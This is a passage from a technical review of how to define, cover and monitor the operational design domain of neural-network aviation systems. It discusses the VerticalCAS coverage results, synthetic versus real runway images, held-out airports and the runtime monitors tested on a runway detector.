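Stefani and colleagues, who work at DLR, want to cover combinations of all parameters. In a companion paper, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), they describe five steps that make this more manageable:

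1. **Grouping.** Developers merge parameters that describe similar conditions. For example, the type and intensity of precipitation could become one parameter. They then have to check that merging doesn't hide a difference that affects safety.
2. **Dependency analysis.** They work out which parameters depend on each other, and whether each relationship follows from physics or has to be estimated from data.
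3. **Constraints.** They use these relationships to remove combinations that can't occur or don't matter for safety. If they are unsure about a combination, they keep it.
4. **Binning.** They divide what remains into bins, which should be narrower where a small change has a greater effect on safety.
5. **Counting.** They count the cells that contain at least one record from a test.

The coverage is then

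coverage = (required cells with at least one record) / (all required cells).

Stefani and colleagues accept only a result of 1. If the result is lower, their software lists the empty cells, the developers create new scenarios to fill them, and the count starts again.

In the landing domain, the stepped limits in *LARD 2.0* would serve as constraints. They allow a bank of 25 degrees at 5 kilometres from the threshold but not at 2 kilometres, so cells that combine a 25-degree bank with a distance of 2 kilometres are excluded. Together, the limits on roll and yaw would reduce the million cells to about 540,000, and the planned poses could fill about 5% of these.

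### The VerticalCAS result

Stefani and colleagues tested the method on VerticalCAS, a research system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, known as the intruder. Five variables describe its ODD.

| Variable | Range | Bins | Bins after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to own aircraft | ±1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own climb rate | ±3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
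| Intruder's climb rate | ±3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 possibilities | 9 | 1 |
| **Cells** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

Most of the reduction came from giving two of the variables a single bin each, which removed 99.7% of the cells.

They then applied two constraints. The first removes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart in altitude to collide in the time left. The intruder flies level in these scenarios, so the altitude difference can shrink by at most 3,200 feet per minute. They count a difference below 100 feet as a conflict, so with t seconds left, the largest difference that matters is

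100 + 3,200 × t/60 feet, up to the limit of 1,500.

With 10 seconds left, this is 633 feet. From about 26 seconds, the whole range matters. This constraint removes about a fifth of the combinations of altitude and time.

The second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, such as when the pilot's aircraft is below the intruder and descending. This applies to half the cells. Together, the two constraints leave 76,416 cells.

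The test data, 1.97 million records from earlier simulations, filled 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%). The constraints left 76,416 cells, of which the data filled 2,001 (2.62%). The percentage fell because 69% of the filled cells were among those removed. This may be because the simulated aircraft followed the system's advice about 30 seconds before the closest approach and then moved apart.

Stefani and colleagues expected low coverage, since nobody had designed the simulations to fill the grid. The size of a dataset is a poor measure of its coverage, as the 1.97 million records included up to 305 for each filled cell. The list of 74,415 empty cells is more useful than the percentage, because each cell describes a situation to simulate. One encounter passes through many cells before the closest approach, so filling the empty cells would probably take far fewer than 74,415 new simulations.

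#### Were the simplifications justified?

Stefani and colleagues say that their method preserves all combinations relevant to safety. This is doubtful, mainly because they reduced two variables to one bin each.

The stated reason for giving the previous advisory a single bin is that it keeps the system's advice consistent and doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft. But the previous advisory also determines which network gives the next advice. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), which introduced VerticalCAS, trained nine networks, one for each previous advisory. A filled cell may therefore contain a test of only one of the nine networks.

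The networks can also fail after one particular advisory. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) found an unsafe case in which the system advised a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute and then a descent. A test at the same positions and speeds, but after a different advisory, would fill the merged cell without exposing this fault. The previous advisory also affects how the aircraft moves next, an effect that *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) includes in its encounter model.

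According to slides from EASA (2024), the agency's research project MLEAP divided the ODD for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, into smaller domains to fit the system's 45 models.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes the intruder's climb rate as another input to each network. Fixing it would not be reasonable, because the ODD includes intruders that climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, not only those in level flight. If both aircraft can climb or descend, the altitude difference can shrink twice as fast, and the whole altitude range matters from 13 seconds before the closest approach instead of 26. On the original grid, the filled cells would make up between 0.01% and 0.1% of the total, depending on how many previous advisories the records in each merged cell contain.

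The constraint on aircraft moving apart is also questionable because the system's advice can change whether they keep moving apart. Suppose the pilot's own aircraft is 500 feet below the intruder and descending, 30 seconds before they pass. If the network wrongly advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, it could reach the intruder's altitude just before they pass. Testing only aircraft that are already converging would miss this error.

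These objections apply more to the demonstration, which Stefani and colleagues call a proof of concept, than to the five steps. The result also doesn't carry over directly to perception. VerticalCAS receives the parameters themselves as input, so any two tests in a cell of the original grid give a network similar numbers. A landing system receives images, and two images from the same pose cell can show different runways in different light.

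### Other ways to measure coverage

Latin hypercube sampling chooses tests that cover each parameter's range evenly. For ten tests, a developer divides each range into ten bins and uses each bin once, in random combinations. Ten poses can fill all 60 bins of the six pose parameters this way, but they fill only ten of the million cells and 150 of the 1,500 pair combinations.

Stefani and colleagues report that ForMuLA combined this kind of sampling with a check that each part of the ODD contained enough examples. In the project's case study, each part combined a mission pattern with an operating environment, and the team judged the result by looking at a plot. The project didn't specify how small the parts should be.

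Geometric measures do not use bins. One calculates how much of the domain lies inside the convex hull of the data. The approach cone has six ranges, which give 64 combinations of extreme values, and the convex hull of these 64 poses fills the whole six-dimensional box. A dataset containing only these poses would therefore score 100% without including any ordinary approaches. Hirschle and colleagues (2024), whose comparison Stefani and colleagues summarise, also examined a measure that places a sphere around each data point. Its result depends on the chosen radius and can exceed 100%.

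Hirschle and colleagues prefer kernel density estimation, which adds up kernels like those that Christensen and colleagues use to derive a domain from recordings. It can show where data are sparse, even when there are too many parameters for a full grid. A developer again has to choose the kernels' width and a threshold, here the density below which a region counts as a gap.

A copula describes how dependent parameters vary together, separately from how each varies on its own. In a landing ODD, it could represent the link between crosswind and yaw, since pilots turn the nose into the wind. Höhndorf and colleagues (2024) combined copulas with a simulation method to concentrate tests on realistic conditions. Stefani and colleagues point out that this doesn't reduce the number of cells. A copula might show that a strong wind from the left with the nose far to the right is very unlikely, but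 a developer who aims to cover every possible cell still has to test that combination.

MLEAP reviewed more than 80 references on completeness and representativeness and tried the most promising methods on tabular data and images. Its final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), identifies more than fifteen factors that affect the two properties, such as the requirements behind the ODD and other aspects of data quality. None of the methods could isolate even some of these factors, and all required expert analysis. The report recommends using the ODD to specify the data in advance, then using the trained model's behaviour to find what is missing.

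For a landing system, covering all pairs or triples of pose parameters is probably the most practical minimum, with density estimation to look for gaps in larger combinations. Covering the full grid may still be feasible for a few parameters that experts expect to interact, such as distance, haze and the sun's height.

### What a filled cell proves

A cell counts as filled even if the network failed on the inputs in it, so a coverage figure is evidence of safety only together with the test results. Stefani and colleagues compare this to the software-testing principle that a test exposes a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault disturbs the program's internal state, and the disturbance reaches the output. Filling a cell meets only the first of these conditions.

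Even if the network gives the right answer, it has done so for only one of the infinitely many images in the cell. With ten bins per parameter, a cell of the *LARD 2.0* cone is 572 metres long and spans 4.8 degrees of yaw and 2 degrees of pitch. In the example camera's image, changes of that size move the runway by up to about 74 pixels sideways and 31 pixels up or down. At 6,000 metres, the runway is only 7 pixels wide and 16 pixels tall. Images in the same cell can also differ in ways that the grid's parameters don't describe.

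#### How many successes are enough

If a network fails in a share p of cases, it passes n independent tests with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A network that fails at least 1% of the time has at most a 4.95% chance (0.99^299) of passing all 299 tests. After 299 successes in a row, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. If one test fails, the same claim requires about 473 tests. After a single success, the developer can conclude with the same confidence only that the failure rate is below 95%.

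These figures apply to whatever the developer sampled from. If the developer draws 300 images from the whole domain in the specified proportions, the figures bound the average failure rate over the domain, but the network could still fail every time in one rare cell. To bound the rate below 1% in each of a million cells separately, the developer would need 300 million images.

#### Images from the same approach

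The calculation also requires independent tests, and images from one approach are not independent. An approach of 150 seconds, recorded at six images a second as in Daedalean's system, gives 900 images. If the network finds the runway in all of them, the formula would give a failure rate below about 0.3%. But all 900 show the same runway on the same day through the same lens. More images of an asphalt runway would not reveal, for example, that the network has trouble with pale concrete.

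Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent tests as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of images, m is the number per approach and ρ is the correlation between results from the same approach. Even with a low correlation of 0.1, 900 images from one approach are worth only about 10 independent ones. To make a claim about approaches in general, a developer would need about 300 separate approaches, at different airports and in different conditions, to reach the 1% bound.

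Cappi and colleagues describe a trade-off between the number of runways in a dataset and the number of images of each. With thousands of images per runway, many are nearly the same, and the network may learn the peculiarities of those runways. With only a few dozen, unusual poses are less likely to appear for each runway, and developers must label more runways to build a dataset of the same size. *LARD 2.0* prioritizes the number of runways and uses 30 poses for each. If a detector worked on every image of the roughly 490 runways reserved for testing, a developer could claim with 95% confidence that it would fail such a test on fewer than 0.6% of similar runways. The claim would not extend to small airfields, because *LARD 2.0* chose its airports from the 300 busiest in the world and left out those with poor satellite images.

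### Whether rare cells need the same attention

Stefani and colleagues require at least one test in every feasible cell, however rarely its conditions occur. Cotroneo and colleagues (2016), who work on software reliability, instead choose tests according to how often each kind of input occurs in service (the operational profile).

The case for using frequencies is that common conditions usually contribute more to the overall risk. Durand and colleagues allowed their runway detector to fail in at most one approach in 10,000. Suppose a condition occurs in one approach in 100 and the detector fails in 2% of those. That condition alone adds a risk of 2 in 10,000, twice the limit. A condition that occurs once in 100,000 approaches adds a tenth of the permitted risk, even if the detector always fails. Running one test in each cell gives the two conditions equal weight and would probably miss the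 more serious problem.

The case for covering every cell is that the frequencies may be wrong or may differ between places. Glare from a low sun straight ahead may be rare across approaches worldwide but common on winter mornings at an airport whose runway points south-east. A detector that always fails in such glare could meet the worldwide limit and still be unsafe at that airport.

Developers can test every required cell at least once and then add more tests where failures would be frequent or severe. If they weight each cell's failure rate by how often its conditions occur in operation, the extra tests in rare cells don't distort the estimate of the overall failure rate. In a grid with millions of cells, they would have to use larger cells or cover only combinations of a few parameters at a time.

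Stefani and colleagues allow developers to drop very unlikely combinations if the certification authority agrees. Removing them from the ODD would be safer than removing them only from the list of tests, because a change to the ODD has to go back to the engineers responsible for the whole aircraft.

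## What the written parameters leave out

A dataset can have an image in every cell of the pose grid and still miss most of what a camera will record. The aircraft's pose determines where the runway's corners appear in the image, but not what the runway or the land around it looks like. Suppose two aircraft are each 3 kilometres from a threshold, on the centreline and a 3-degree path. One is approaching a dry asphalt runway with fresh markings, between green summer fields and under high cloud. The other is approaching a wet concrete runway with worn markings, beside a motorway, with a low winter sun ahead and dirt on the lens. Both images belong to the same cell, so either one alone is enough to count that cell as covered.

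### Variation inside a cell

The failure rate that a developer measures in a cell is an average over all the conditions the grid ignores:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

The measured failure rate is an average of the rates in each condition the written parameters leave out, weighted by the share of images with that condition. If a detector fails on 0.1% of dry runways and 5% of wet ones, and 1% of the test images show a wet runway, the measured failure rate is 0.15%. At an airport where the runway is wet in 20% of approaches, the actual rate is 1.08%, about seven times as high, even though the pose grid looks the same.

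Making wetness a parameter would expose the problem but double the number of cells, and each further parameter would multiply that number again. Parameters could be added indefinitely. Acubed's *Airbus Validates Computer Vision-Based Technologies to Increase Safety Through Automation* gives the real example of an elephant on a runway at an African airport.

One way to choose among candidate parameters is to measure how much each affects accuracy. Lindén and colleagues trained detectors on simulated approaches to Lisbon at 2 pm, with no clouds, level wings and the nose aligned with the runway. They then varied one condition at a time in the test images. Changing the airport reduced accuracy far more than changing any other condition. Clouds and time of day mattered mostly at long range, and the aircraft's attitude mostly close to the runway.

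This kind of test can miss conditions that are harmful only in combination, such as a wet runway with a low sun. It also can't reveal the effect of a condition that the simulator doesn't render. Lindén and colleagues planned to include rain but dropped it because the simulator rendered the wrong textures. A parameter missing from both the ODD and the simulator would go unnoticed until it caused the kind of error that Kaakai and colleagues call novelty.

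Developers can also record a condition without adding it to the grid. Acubed's *Beyond the Image* describes attaching information about the surroundings to each image, because recordings from the same airport and runway can produce drastically different results. With these labels, a developer can compare all images of wet runways with all images of dry ones, without needing both in every cell. The comparison would reveal a general weakness on wet runways, though it could miss one that appears only at certain distances.

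### The same poses in five image sources

*LARD 2.0* can change the appearance of a scene while keeping the pose the same, because its generator sends one list of poses to five image sources. ArcGIS and Bing Maps lay flat satellite pictures over a model of the terrain. X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator draw three-dimensional scenes, and Google Earth Studio combines satellite pictures with three-dimensional buildings.

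*LARD 2.0* used these images to train eleven detectors with the same YOLOv11 design and settings. Five were each trained on a single source, five on all sources but one, and one on all five. Each detector was then tested on finding runways in images from every source, at airports not in its training data.

| Training images | Result |
|---|---|
| X-Plane only | Good on X-Plane, poor on the other four sources, and the lowest overall score |
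| ArcGIS only or Bing Maps only | Fairly good on each other's images, weaker on Flight Simulator and Google Earth Studio |
| Google Earth Studio only | The best overall score from a single source, with better transfer to most of the others |
| Four sources | Close to the detector trained on all five, including on the omitted source |
| All five sources | The best overall score |

The single-source training sets came from the same planned poses, so they would cover a pose grid similarly. The sets weren't identical, because quality control removed about a quarter of all planned images, and more from some sources than from others, but the differences in transfer were much too large for pose coverage to explain. A developer who knew only how well each dataset filled the grid could not have predicted that the X-Plane detector would do so badly on images from other sources.

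A shortage of training images is also an unlikely explanation, since the X-Plane detector worked well on new airports in X-Plane. *LARD 2.0* suggests that the detector had adapted too closely to the simulator's runway models and textures. It may have learned features that identify a runway in X-Plane but not in a satellite picture.

The advantage of using all five sources is harder to interpret, because that detector had roughly five times as many training images as the single-source ones and was trained on every source in the test. The detectors trained on four sources are more informative, because they were also tested on the fifth, which was not in their training data. Their good results suggest that training on varied renderings helps with an unfamiliar one. But more sources did not always help, since the detector trained without Google Earth Studio did better on Flight Simulator images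 than the one trained on all five.

This experiment uses only synthetic test images, so it compares synthetic sources with each other and does not measure transfer to real flight. The ranking could be different on photographs.

### From synthetic images to photographs

X-Plane did much better in a test with photographs. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on images from X-Plane 12, on real images recorded by an aircraft in the United States, or on both. They tested the detectors on 200 daytime and 200 night photographs from eight airports that were in none of the training sets.

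The scores in the table are average precision on a scale from 0 to 100, with the same ten IoU thresholds that Lindén and colleagues use. Loosely fitting boxes also lower the score, so a score of 43 doesn't mean the detector misses 57% of runways.

| Training images | Score by day | Score at night |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real, all by day | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| 10,000 synthetic, all by day | 59.0 | Not reported |
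| 1,000 real and 10,000 synthetic, all by day | 65.3 | Not reported |
| 10,000 synthetic, half at night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| 1,000 real by day and 10,000 synthetic, half at night | 66.8 | 43.4 |

By day, the detector trained only on synthetic images scored as well as the one trained only on real images. But the synthetic set had ten times as many images, from 199 airports instead of 19, so the result doesn't show that a synthetic image is as useful as a real one. Chigot and colleagues also started with a network already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, which they think helped it recognise real runways.

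Many of the real images were nearly identical. Software labelled them using the aircraft's satellite position, so some labels were probably wrong, and label errors in the test images would lower the score of even a perfect detector. The most reliable finding is that combining real and synthetic images worked better than using either alone, by about 6 points in daylight.

The detector trained on real daytime images nearly failed at night, when lights outline the runway and the colours and textures it had learned disappear. Detectors whose training included synthetic night images scored 28 points higher. Chigot and colleagues attribute the difference to the missing night examples. This is plausible, but they did not report how a detector trained on synthetic daytime images performs at night, so some of the gain may have come from the additional images and airports.

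Adding real daytime images to the training set with synthetic night images raised the daytime score by 9.2 points but, surprisingly, the night score by only 0.2. Chigot and colleagues also tried a training method that penalises the network for representing real and synthetic runways differently. It achieved the best scores in both conditions, 67.5 by day and 43.8 at night, but improved on simply mixing the images by less than one point and still left a gap of almost 24 points between day and night.

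#### Rain and fog

There is much less evidence on bad weather. Chigot and colleagues left fog and snow for future work, and *LARD 2.0* restricted its dataset to good weather. Fritsch and colleagues have real images from various times of day and weather conditions, but they report only overall scores, and their training set has few night scenes. None of these studies gives a score for rain or fog, so a developer could not use them to justify including either condition in an ODD.

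An overall score on varied weather wouldn't be enough, because averaging could hide failures in fog. The developer would need a separate result for fog, preferably at several distances.

#### Why the gap changes with the network

The drop in performance from synthetic to real images also depends on the network. In *Training Deep Learning Models on Synthetic Images*, Rüter (2026) trained more than 1,700 network variants on synthetic images and tested them on real ones. The tasks included finding the basket at the end of a refuelling hose and identifying the parts of a landscape from a low-flying aircraft, but not detecting runways.

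Some networks performed much better on real images than others, and much of the difference came from the backbone, the part that extracts visual features. Randomly changing the colours of the training images also helped considerably, which suggests differences in colour cause a good part of the gap.

If the same holds for runways, a developer can't measure the gap once for a simulator and reuse the result for every network. A new backbone might rely more on the simulator's colours than the old one did, so the developer would have to repeat the comparison with real images.

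### Widening a domain with synthetic images

Acubed combines flight recordings with synthetic images to make a domain larger. A diagram in Stoschek (2025), *Vision-Based Aircraft Functions for Autonomous Flight Systems*, shows real recordings covering an ODD and synthetic images adding to them to cover an "Extended Operational Design Domain". The diagram spans the approach, the landing and the roll along the runway. Stoschek labels its data as illustrative and gives no performance figures, so the presentation does not show that the method works.

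The name of Acubed's extension is easy to confuse with the Extended ODD category in *LARD 2.0*, which is a margin around the pose limits. Acubed's extension can add whole conditions, such as night.

The recordings come from cameras on Acubed's own aircraft, which flies to airports across the United States. Engineers use a modified commercial flight simulator and Unreal Engine, which renders video games and films, to create images of what the flights did not capture. They can change the clouds and the position of the sun, and add night, poor visibility or unusual aircraft attitudes. Acubed's *The Promise of Synthetic Data and Simulation to Accelerate Autonomous Flight* says some of these conditions would be too dangerous for a test pilot, but acknowledges that real data are often best.

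To extend its landing system to night, Acubed added new cameras and flew night missions at almost all the local airports, according to its *Wayfinding, Day or Night*. It combined these recordings with synthetic night images to train a single network for day and night. In *Filling the Gaps*, Rüter, Maienschein and colleagues take a related approach for drones, using synthetic low-altitude images to increase coverage of the ODD.

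#### When a synthetic image can count as coverage

Using synthetic images for testing requires different evidence from using them for training. A developer can add synthetic night images to the training set and check on real night images whether they helped, as Chigot and colleagues did. If they helped, it doesn't matter much whether they looked realistic. But when a synthetic image fills a cell in the test set, the developer is claiming that the detector's result on that image predicts its result in flight. Chigot and colleagues' night scores don't support this claim, because they come from real test images and don't show how well results on synthetic images would have predicted them.

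In a white paper on defence, Thales (2026) asks for statistics showing that synthetic data have the characteristics and quality of real data, and for performance tests showing that the two are interchangeable for equivalent models. These requirements are reasonable, but a developer can meet both with misleading data. For example, two sets of images could have the same distributions of brightness and contrast even if only one contains tyre marks.

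Average performance can also hide a mismatch between real and synthetic images. Suppose a developer records 200 real images and renders a synthetic copy of each, with the same airport, pose, time and weather. The detector fails on ten real images and ten synthetic ones, a 5% failure rate on both. If it fails on the same ten pairs, the synthetic images predict its behaviour on the real ones well. If the failures have no pairs in common, the synthetic test would lead developers to work on the wrong conditions.

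Results therefore have to match pair by pair, or at least cell by cell. Cappi and colleagues made a simpler comparison, placing one photograph of a landing next to copies from Google Earth Studio and Flight Simulator. They found the runway's surroundings very similar despite different weather. Comparing images by eye helps catch obvious errors, but a network may respond to textures that a person would overlook.

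The developer has to make this comparison for each important condition, because a simulator could render daylight accurately and runway lights badly. This is difficult where there are few or no real images, which is where developers most need synthetic ones. They can partly address this by checking whether performance declines similarly on real and synthetic images as visibility falls, for example from 10 to 5 to 3 kilometres. Good agreement would support using synthetic images for 4 kilometres, but a claim about 1 kilometre would be an extrapolation.

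A developer could also publish two coverage figures, one for real images alone and one that includes synthetic images. If real images covered 40% of the required combinations and adding synthetic images raised coverage to 100%, an authority would see how much of the safety case depends on the simulator.

### Airports as a finite list

Most ODD parameters are numbers, so tests at path angles of 2.8 and 3.0 degrees provide some evidence about 2.9. But the appearance of airports does not vary along a scale, so tests at Lisbon and at Hamad International in Qatar provide no definite evidence about a third airport.

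In the experiment by Lindén and colleagues, the detectors trained on data from Lisbon became much less accurate at Paris-Orly, and at Hamad their accuracy fell to a fraction of what it had been. The researchers thought Lisbon looked more like Orly than like Hamad, so similarity between airports may help detectors transfer, but they had no measure of similarity that would have predicted either result.

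Developers can describe an airport partly by properties such as runway width, slope and surface, instead of by name alone. These properties help them choose a varied set of airports and sometimes allow interpolation. For example, a detector tested on runways 30 and 60 metres wide may well handle one that is 45 metres wide. But the properties leave out the arrangement of roads, buildings and water around each runway. A table like Werner and colleagues' could list every permitted airport, but it would not show which ones a network would process similarly.

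#### Why developers separate images by airport

If developers divide images at random between training and testing, nearly identical images can end up in both sets. With a camera that takes six images a second, one image might go into the training set and the next, taken 10 metres further on, into the test set. The network could then get a high test score by memorising the surroundings of that runway.

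Keeping each runway on one side of the split only partly prevents this. The example scenario in *LARD 2.0* lists Toulouse-Blagnac as four runways, because it has two parallel strips that pilots can use in either direction. If 14R were in the training set and 14L in the test set, the network would be tested on buildings and countryside it had been trained on, viewed from nearly the same direction. *LARD 2.0* therefore puts all of an airport's runways on the same side.

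Fritsch and colleagues do the same with their real images. Their training set has 6,730 images from 230 approaches at 95 airports. The validation set, which developers typically use to compare versions of a network, has 712 images from 40 approaches at ten other airports. The test set has 683 images from 38 approaches at another ten.

How the data is split between training and testing can change whether synthetic images seem useful. Lindén and colleagues divided ten real landing videos from Stockholm Skavsta between training and testing. Adding synthetic images raised average precision from 78.5 to 79.5, which was not statistically significant. They suspected that the benefit would be larger at an unfamiliar runway. Chigot and colleagues later tested at unfamiliar airports and found a gain of 6.7 points, from 58.6 to 65.3. This fits the prediction, although the comparison isn't exact because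 the two studies used different images.

#### What a held-out airport tests

A held-out airport tests whether a detector works at a place it has never seen, so the relevant sample size is the number of airports, not images. If a detector meets its requirement at all of ten randomly chosen airports, a developer can be 95% confident only that it would fail at fewer than 26% of similar airports. With the eight test airports of Chigot and colleagues, the limit would be 31%. *LARD 2.0* reserves about 130 airports for testing, which would lower the limit to 2.3%, but only for synthetic images.

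This calculation also assumes that the test airports resemble those where the system will operate. Stoschek notes that 90% of aircraft operate at fewer than 10% of all airports. Choosing the busiest airports, as *LARD 2.0* does, is therefore an efficient way to represent most traffic. But Airbus hopes to serve airports without advanced ground equipment, according to SAE International's *How Airbus is Developing Artificial Intelligence for Future Cockpits* (2026). Many of these are probably smaller and less busy, so developers would need to test at such airports.

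A developer who wants approval for a fixed list of airports can avoid this problem by collecting images at every one of them. The network may then learn each airport's surroundings without harming the safety case, since it will never be used anywhere else. The test images would have to come from different days and seasons than the training images, because even a familiar airport changes. *LARD 2.0* found that recorded runway corners can be several metres off after maintenance crews repaint the markings. A construction site or a new taxiway could also make an approved airport look unfamiliar, and the list of airports would not show the change.

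## Checking in flight that the aircraft is inside the domain

The evidence a developer collects about a landing system applies only while the aircraft is inside the ODD, and an aircraft can leave it in the middle of an approach. EASA therefore expects a system to be able to check in operation that its inputs are within the specified limits. A runtime monitor does this alongside the neural network, and determines, usually image by image, whether the aircraft's other systems may use the network's output.

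Dario and colleagues distinguish three types of monitor and built one of each for a runway detector.

| Monitor | What it checks | Rule in the runway experiment |
|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | Position and attitude from other sensors | Reject if any pose parameter is outside the approach cone |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor | Four measures of the image | Reject if any measure is extreme compared with the training images |
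| Out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor | Values inside the detector | Reject if the values differ from those behind correct detections |

The first two run before the detector, so an image that either one rejects never reaches it. The OMS monitor can run only after the detector has processed the image.

### How each monitor decides

The ODD monitor compares the six numbers that describe the aircraft's pose with twelve limits. Engineers can review and certify these comparisons like ordinary software. In an aircraft, the numbers would come from satellite and inertial sensors, not from the network. But the monitor can check only what the aircraft measures. In this experiment that was only the pose, so a foggy image would pass if the pose was within the limits.

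The OOD monitor uses only the image. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, by Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) at DLR, explains how to compute its four measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Brightness** is the average grey level. Very low or high values suggest a badly exposed image.
- **Saturation** is the average strength of the colours, which haze reduces.
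- **Entropy** stands in for contrast. If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey level i, the entropy is −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), divided by its maximum of 8. A uniformly grey image scores 0, and an image that uses all 256 grey levels equally scores 1.
- **Amount of edges** is the share of pixels where a filter for sudden changes in brightness gives a strong response. Blur lowers it.

Dario and colleagues fit a curve to the distribution of each measure over the training images and cut off the extremes, for example at 1%. An image counts as OOD if any of its measures falls in the cut-off part. Torens and colleagues also describe a stricter version that considers the measures together, because an image can have ordinary brightness and saturation in a combination that never occurred in training.

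None of the four measures describes what is in the image. Shuffling all the pixels would leave the first three unchanged. In the earlier example at 6,000 metres, the runway covers fewer than one pixel in 10,000, so replacing it with grass would barely change any of the four.

The OMS monitor tries to detect the network's wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar images. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that developers should judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it discards. A network can handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on familiar ones, so a monitor that spots unfamiliar images well can give a false impression of safety.

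For each runway box the detector outputs, the OMS monitor reads the values in the last layer before the output. During development, Dario and colleagues collected these values for correct detections in the training images, sorted them into groups and recorded the range of each value within each group. In operation, the monitor rejects a detection whose values don't fit the ranges of any group. Other checks on the network's output are of the same type, such as confidence scores, uncertainty estimates and RAIM-style checks of the runway's corners.

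*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* proposes a more transparent check inside the network. It breaks down the network's internal description of each image patch into a few of 512 recurring patterns. Patterns that occur about equally often in four image sources probably represent the runway and its surroundings, while those concentrated in one or two probably represent a rendering style. The monitor accepts an image if enough of the relevant patterns are present. Using 34 patterns, it scored an image with a runway higher than one without in 96% of pairs.

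That test was easy because the rejected images were crops chosen to exclude all four runway corners. A landing system must also detect when the network has misplaced the corners of a visible runway, which the experiment didn't measure.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested their three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images, each containing one runway. They counted the detector as wrong if it missed the runway or drew a box that didn't match it closely enough (an IoU below 0.7), which happened on 20.2% of the images.

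The first three columns of results are percentages of all images. The last column, calculated from them, is the share of rejected images on which the detector was wrong.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors left | Correct images rejected | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
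| ODD and OMS | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 27% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Using all three monitors cuts the share of images with an undetected error by about half, from 20.2% to 10.5%, but mostly because the monitors discard 41% of the images. The detector is still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accept.

The ODD monitor rejected about 453 images, of which roughly 102 were errors. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 92 errors. The difference of ten could easily be due to chance, especially since the images come from only 79 runways and images of the same runway resemble each other.

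The OOD monitor did no better. Adding it to the other two monitors rejects another 13.1% of images, 2.3% with detector errors and 10.8% without. The detector was therefore wrong on 18% of the additional rejections, the same rate as among all the images that the other two monitors had accepted. In total, the OOD monitor rejected 19% of the test images. A threshold that cuts off the lowest and highest 1% on each of four measures should reject at most about 8% of images like those in training. If Dario and colleagues used that threshold, the 22 runways in the training set were probably too few to represent the normal range of appearances.

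Only the OMS monitor was clearly better than chance. It caught nearly as many errors as either of the other two monitors and rejected fewer than half as many correct images.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because a combination catches almost as many errors as the sum of what its members catch separately. However, three monitors that rejected images at random would show the same pattern, since they would rarely reject the same images. The result therefore shows that the monitors overlap little, but not that any of them responds to the causes of errors.

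#### Which errors are dangerous

The score also treats all errors alike. The detector's precision of 0.869 and recall of 0.781 imply that for every 100 images, it missed 22 runways and drew 12 wrong boxes. It must therefore have drawn no box at all in at least 10 of the 100 images. (A recall of 0.781 with one runway per image also implies errors on 21.9% of images. Dario and colleagues don't explain why they report 20.2%.)

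During an approach, the runway should be in view, so the system can recognize an empty output as a failure without a separate monitor. The aircraft would lose guidance, which can be serious, but it would not steer by a false position. A bounding box in the wrong place is more dangerous because later stages may turn it into a plausible but wrong pose. An evaluation for landing should therefore count missing and misleading outputs separately.

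#### What the result says about the written boundary

This detector's failures were almost unrelated to the limits of the approach cone, perhaps because the rejected images were only slightly outside the cone or because the runway's appearance mattered more than the aircraft's pose.

The ODD monitor can still be useful. It is meant to keep the system within conditions for which the developer has evidence, so rejecting a pose outside the cone is correct even if the detector would have found the runway. The 15.9% of images rejected "wrongly" also depends on how many test poses were outside the cone. If crews in service stay inside it on nearly every approach, a monitor with accurate sensors would seldom intervene. But the result means a developer cannot assume that enforcing the written limits will remove many of the network's errors.

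The experiment also used only one small detector, YOLOv5-n, trained on 6,410 images, and a network that fails on one image in five is far from ready for landing. A better detector might work almost perfectly inside the cone and fail mainly outside it, which would make the ODD monitor more valuable. The monitor also received the exact pose that generated each image, whereas real sensors would cause additional mistakes near the ODD's limits. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too great for a safety-critical system.

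### Blur, fog and noise

Dario and colleagues then degraded the same images with five effects: excess brightness, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog and random noise, each at three levels. The recorded poses stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the degradation. The detector's error rate rose to between 24% (light fog) and 82% (the heaviest noise).

The OOD monitor left no errors at the two higher levels of defocus blur or at any level of noise, but only because it rejected nearly every image. It did so even at the lowest level of noise, where the detector was still right on 68% of images. In the heaviest fog, it rejected 95% of images, although the detector was wrong on only 29%. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such conditions should be rare. That may be true of sensor noise, but a landing aid whose ODD includes fog would need a monitor trained on foggy images.

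At the middle level of frosted blur, the monitor rejected 19% of images, the same share as without corruption, even though the detector's error rate nearly doubled to 39%. The blur did not change the four measures enough to raise the rejection rate.

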